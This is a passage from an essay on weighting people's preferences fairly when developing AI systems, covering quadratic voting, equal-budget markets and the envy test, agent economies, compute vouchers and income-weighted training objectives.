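The result in the last row is partly luck, because the memory question happens to matter equally to everyone. If B's users had only 0.0001 at stake in that question too, they would split their credits evenly and B would win the second version by about 2,800 to 707. Equal credits show what matters most to each person, but not whether one person has more at stake overall than another. Income-weighted dollars are an attempt to measure that difference.

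Quadratic voting is even more vulnerable to fake accounts than a plain vote. Someone with 100 credits in one account can cast ten votes, but she could cast 100 if she spread the credits over 100 accounts. Two friends who care about different questions can also gain by cooperating. Alone, each can cast ten votes on her own question, but if both split their credits evenly between the two questions, each question gets about 14 votes.

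The credits must also be impossible to sell. A student who is short of rent might sell hers for $20, and by her own judgement she would be better off. But if enough people did the same, the richest voters would again have the most votes. Banning sales is easy, but stopping a buyer from paying people to vote as he asks is much harder. Secret ballots help, because the buyer can't check how people voted.

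### Equal budgets and the envy test

Dworkin doubted that moving a book to a richer reader made anything better, but he did not object to markets as such. He imagined shipwrecked people dividing up an island by auction. Each gets the same number of clamshells to bid with, and they keep adjusting the prices until every lot has a buyer and the division passes the envy test, meaning that nobody prefers someone else's purchases to their own.

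Suppose a designer and a translator each get 100 credits to spend on ten fast hours of computing time and 40 slow ones. The designer would give up as many as six slow hours for a fast one, the translator only two. At prices of 10 credits for a fast hour and 2.5 for a slow one, the designer buys all the fast hours and the translator buys all the slow ones. Neither envies the other, since each could have bought the other's hours and chose not to. Both prefer this to an equal split of five fast hours and 20 slow ones.

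Economists call such a result a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. If their incomes were unequal, with 900 credits for the designer and 100 for the translator, the designer would end up with all ten fast hours and 30 of the slow ones, and the translator would envy her.

Some things can't be divided up this way, such as a single place in a queue. *Constrained Pseudo-Market Equilibrium* (Echenique, Miralles and Zhang, 2020) builds on a 1979 solution in which people buy chances of getting what they want with "funny money" that is useful only inside the market. Two people who spend the same on the place each get a 50% chance of it. Someone who needs it less can buy a smaller chance and spend the rest of her budget on something else.

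Echenique and colleagues show that such a market can also meet rules about the overall result. For example, if every region needs a minimum number of doctors, a doctor pays extra for a post at a popular hospital, because taking it makes the minimum harder to meet elsewhere. They prove that the outcome is free of envy when budgets are equal and the rules don't single out individuals. They also consider cases where nobody should lose what they already have, such as university staff changing offices. In those cases, part of each person's budget comes from the value of what they already hold. If an AI company made the same promise to its existing subscribers, people would start with unequal budgets.

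*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving each user the same amount of a virtual currency. The user's AI agent would then bid for shared resources such as computing power, access to private datasets and places at the front of the queue. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, hope that the results would pass Dworkin's envy test and depend on what people want rather than on how good their agents are.

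In one example, two people's agents want the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. One agent gives way and receives some of the other's currency, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more. If the holiday were the only decision, the currency would have no later use, so both agents would bid everything they had, and the bids would reveal as little as they do when people vote on a single question.

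Tomašev and colleagues accept that equal budgets may not make up for differences between agents, because a better agent may bid more cleverly or get more from the same computing time. The auction doesn't distribute the agents themselves, so a user could be content with her ten hours and still envy what someone else's agent does with ten. The auction also leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one to bid for them.

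The currency raises the same problem as votes that people can sell. Tomašev and colleagues consider letting users exchange it for ordinary money, mostly when discussing the risk that a crash among agents could spread to the wider economy. They say regulators would have to make sure that such exchanges didn't defeat the currency's purpose. If people could buy as much of it as they liked, budgets would start out equal, but richer people could then buy larger ones.

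The envy test can't show whether behaviour that all users share was chosen fairly. Everyone gets the same refusal rules and the same skill in Swahili, so nobody can envy anyone else's share, even if the developer ignored half the users when it made those choices. Equal budgets help with shared behaviour only if people spend them on influencing the decisions, as in quadratic voting.

An ordinary company is unlikely to give a free user the same budget as someone who pays $200 a month. A university, employer or government that has bought computing time for a group of people has no commercial reason to give them different budgets, and could start with a shared queue.

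### Vouchers and two ways of deciding

Krier proposes that governments or charities fund vouchers so that people on low incomes can afford an agent to bargain for them. He compares these to Sweden's school vouchers, which let parents choose a school at public expense, and to public defenders in criminal courts. The vouchers would be generous for taking part in democratic decisions and for choices about healthcare or education, but wouldn't cover disputes over garage parking.

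Krier acknowledges that his plan has a drawback, because somebody has to decide centrally what counts as essential. As an alternative, he suggests giving people a basic allowance of computing credits to spend however they like, perhaps with extra support for democratic and legal matters. He expects the cost to fall towards zero as agents become cheap.

A voucher pays for an agent to negotiate on a family's behalf, but it doesn't change the family's wealth. In the earlier example, a family with $20,000 would accept $1 to put up with a truck's fumes, and a family with $200,000 would want $10. A free, excellent agent would help the poorer family get $3 instead of $1, but the truck would still drive down its street. Vouchers correct for unequal representation, but wealth weighting would remain even if everyone had the same agent.

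Krier partly accepts this. His agents would use WTP to decide commercial matters such as delivery routes, but would switch to giving each person an equal vote, regardless of wealth, on community values.

It is hard to decide which questions to settle by equal votes and which by willingness to pay. Krier gives the character of a neighbourhood as an example of a question for equal votes. Yet he calls the case of a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential area "a simple matter of economics", and has the developer's agent buy the homeowners' consent. Both treatments are defensible, and they can give opposite results. A rich developer would prefer to pay, while many poor residents would prefer to vote, so whoever sorts questions into the two groups has much of the power that the system was meant to spread.

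Using payment for private purchases and votes for shared behaviour works fairly well for an AI model. A company can sell computing time for money and put its refusal rules to a vote. Neither method suits research priorities, because payment favours an improvement for lawyers over one for care workers, and equal votes favour whatever helps the most people, even if it helps each of them only slightly.

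Agents could also make equal credits more practical. Few people want to divide 100 credits among 50 questions about a model's behaviour, but an agent that knew its user well could do it for her. Krier imagines agents that continuously take part in policy decisions and refer some decisions to experts their users trust. He worries that small groups could use the same tools to delay decisions that most people want, and says such systems still need a lot of design work.

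### Putting the weights into training

A developer who trains a model on prices can correct them during training, but has to do it in the right place. Take the earlier lawyer, who would pay $10 for a better answer, and the student, who would pay $1 for one that matters just as much to her, and suppose the student has a tenth of the lawyer's income. Without a correction, training aims for score gaps of 10 and 1. Let d be the gap in scores, w the price and a the person's weight. The developer could minimise either of these:

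(d − a × w)²

a × (d − w)²

The first formula changes the price. With weights of 0.1 for the lawyer and 1 for the student, the target gap is 1 in both cases, which is correct. The second formula counts the student's label ten times as heavily as the lawyer's, but the target gaps are still 10 for the lawyer and 1 for the student, so it only makes the model fit the student's low price more closely. A developer who collected more labels from poorer people would make the same mistake.

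Recent work on combining different people's preferences in training, such as that by Gölz and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, mostly puts everyone's preferences on the same scale from the start. This keeps money out of the calculation but, like dividing bids by their spread, gives someone who barely cares as much influence as someone with a great deal at stake. In Ding and colleagues' method, the developer openly sets how much extra weight a group gets. This method could be used to apply income weights, but it doesn't determine what those weights should be.

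Whitfill and Slocum also mention, but leave for future work, the idea of having each labeller divide a fixed budget among all the prompts. This would work like equal credits. A labeller who put $50 on a medical correction would have less for everything else, so she would have a reason not to exaggerate its value. With about 5,000 comparisons each, labellers could hardly keep track of such a budget themselves and would probably need to price a few dozen comparisons at a time.

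Instead of maximizing the total benefit across users, a developer could improve the model for whichever group it serves worst. The developer wouldn't have to decide how much a poor person's dollar should count relative to a rich person's, but would need a way to tell which group is served worst. This approach can also be wasteful, because it would put a tiny gain for a thousand badly served users ahead of a large gain for a million others.

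### The case against correcting at all

Correcting the weighting can make the outcome worse. Tomašev and colleagues explain that economists use the term "price of fairness" for the utility people lose when a decision has to meet a standard of fairness. In the second version of the example, equal votes choose an improvement worth 0.04 over one worth 0.1, so the price is 60% of what the developer could have achieved. Using unweighted total WTP would have led to the better choice. Economists who prefer to redistribute through taxes would add that a correction gives up value that the winners could have been made to share.

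A company is most likely to object that the correction would reduce its revenue. Whether it does depends on how much each group pays. Suppose a quarter of each group would cancel if the company chose the other group's improvement. If everyone has the same $20 monthly plan, choosing A loses 100 of B's customers and $2,000 a month, while choosing B loses 25 of A's customers and $500 a month, so the correction saves $1,500 a month. If A's customers pay $200 a month instead, choosing B loses $5,000 a month. That is $3,000 more than choosing A would lose, and some of that money might have paid for free access.

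Correcting by income also requires knowing what people earn. Many users would reasonably object to giving an AI company their tax returns as well as their conversations. A company that knows a lawyer earns $200,000 can give her dollars less weight when it trains its model, but it can also charge her more. Surveying separate volunteers avoids most of this problem. Giving everyone equal votes or credits avoids it entirely but requires proof of identity, which some people would mind just as much.

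The hardest objection is about who should choose the weights. Voters can replace a government that uses an η of 1.3, and in the United States a new president did reverse the policy, but nobody elects an AI company. Its users also live in many countries, whereas the Green Book's appraisals normally cover only UK residents. If the company counted everyone, an η of 1 would give a dollar from a farmer with $2,000 a year 25 times the weight of a dollar from an American with $50,000, and an η of 1.3 would give it 66 times the weight. Tomašev and colleagues note that people's ideas of fairness differ between cultures, so it isn't obvious which public the company should ask.

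Leaving the dollars unweighted doesn't avoid the problem, because it also gives people unequal influence that nobody voted for. But a company can make the choice public without claiming the right to settle it, by following the Treasury's rule of showing both sets of figures. A developer could publish that A wins by 25% in unweighted dollars and B wins by eight to one with an η of 1, say which it chose and why, and let its users and critics dispute the reasons.
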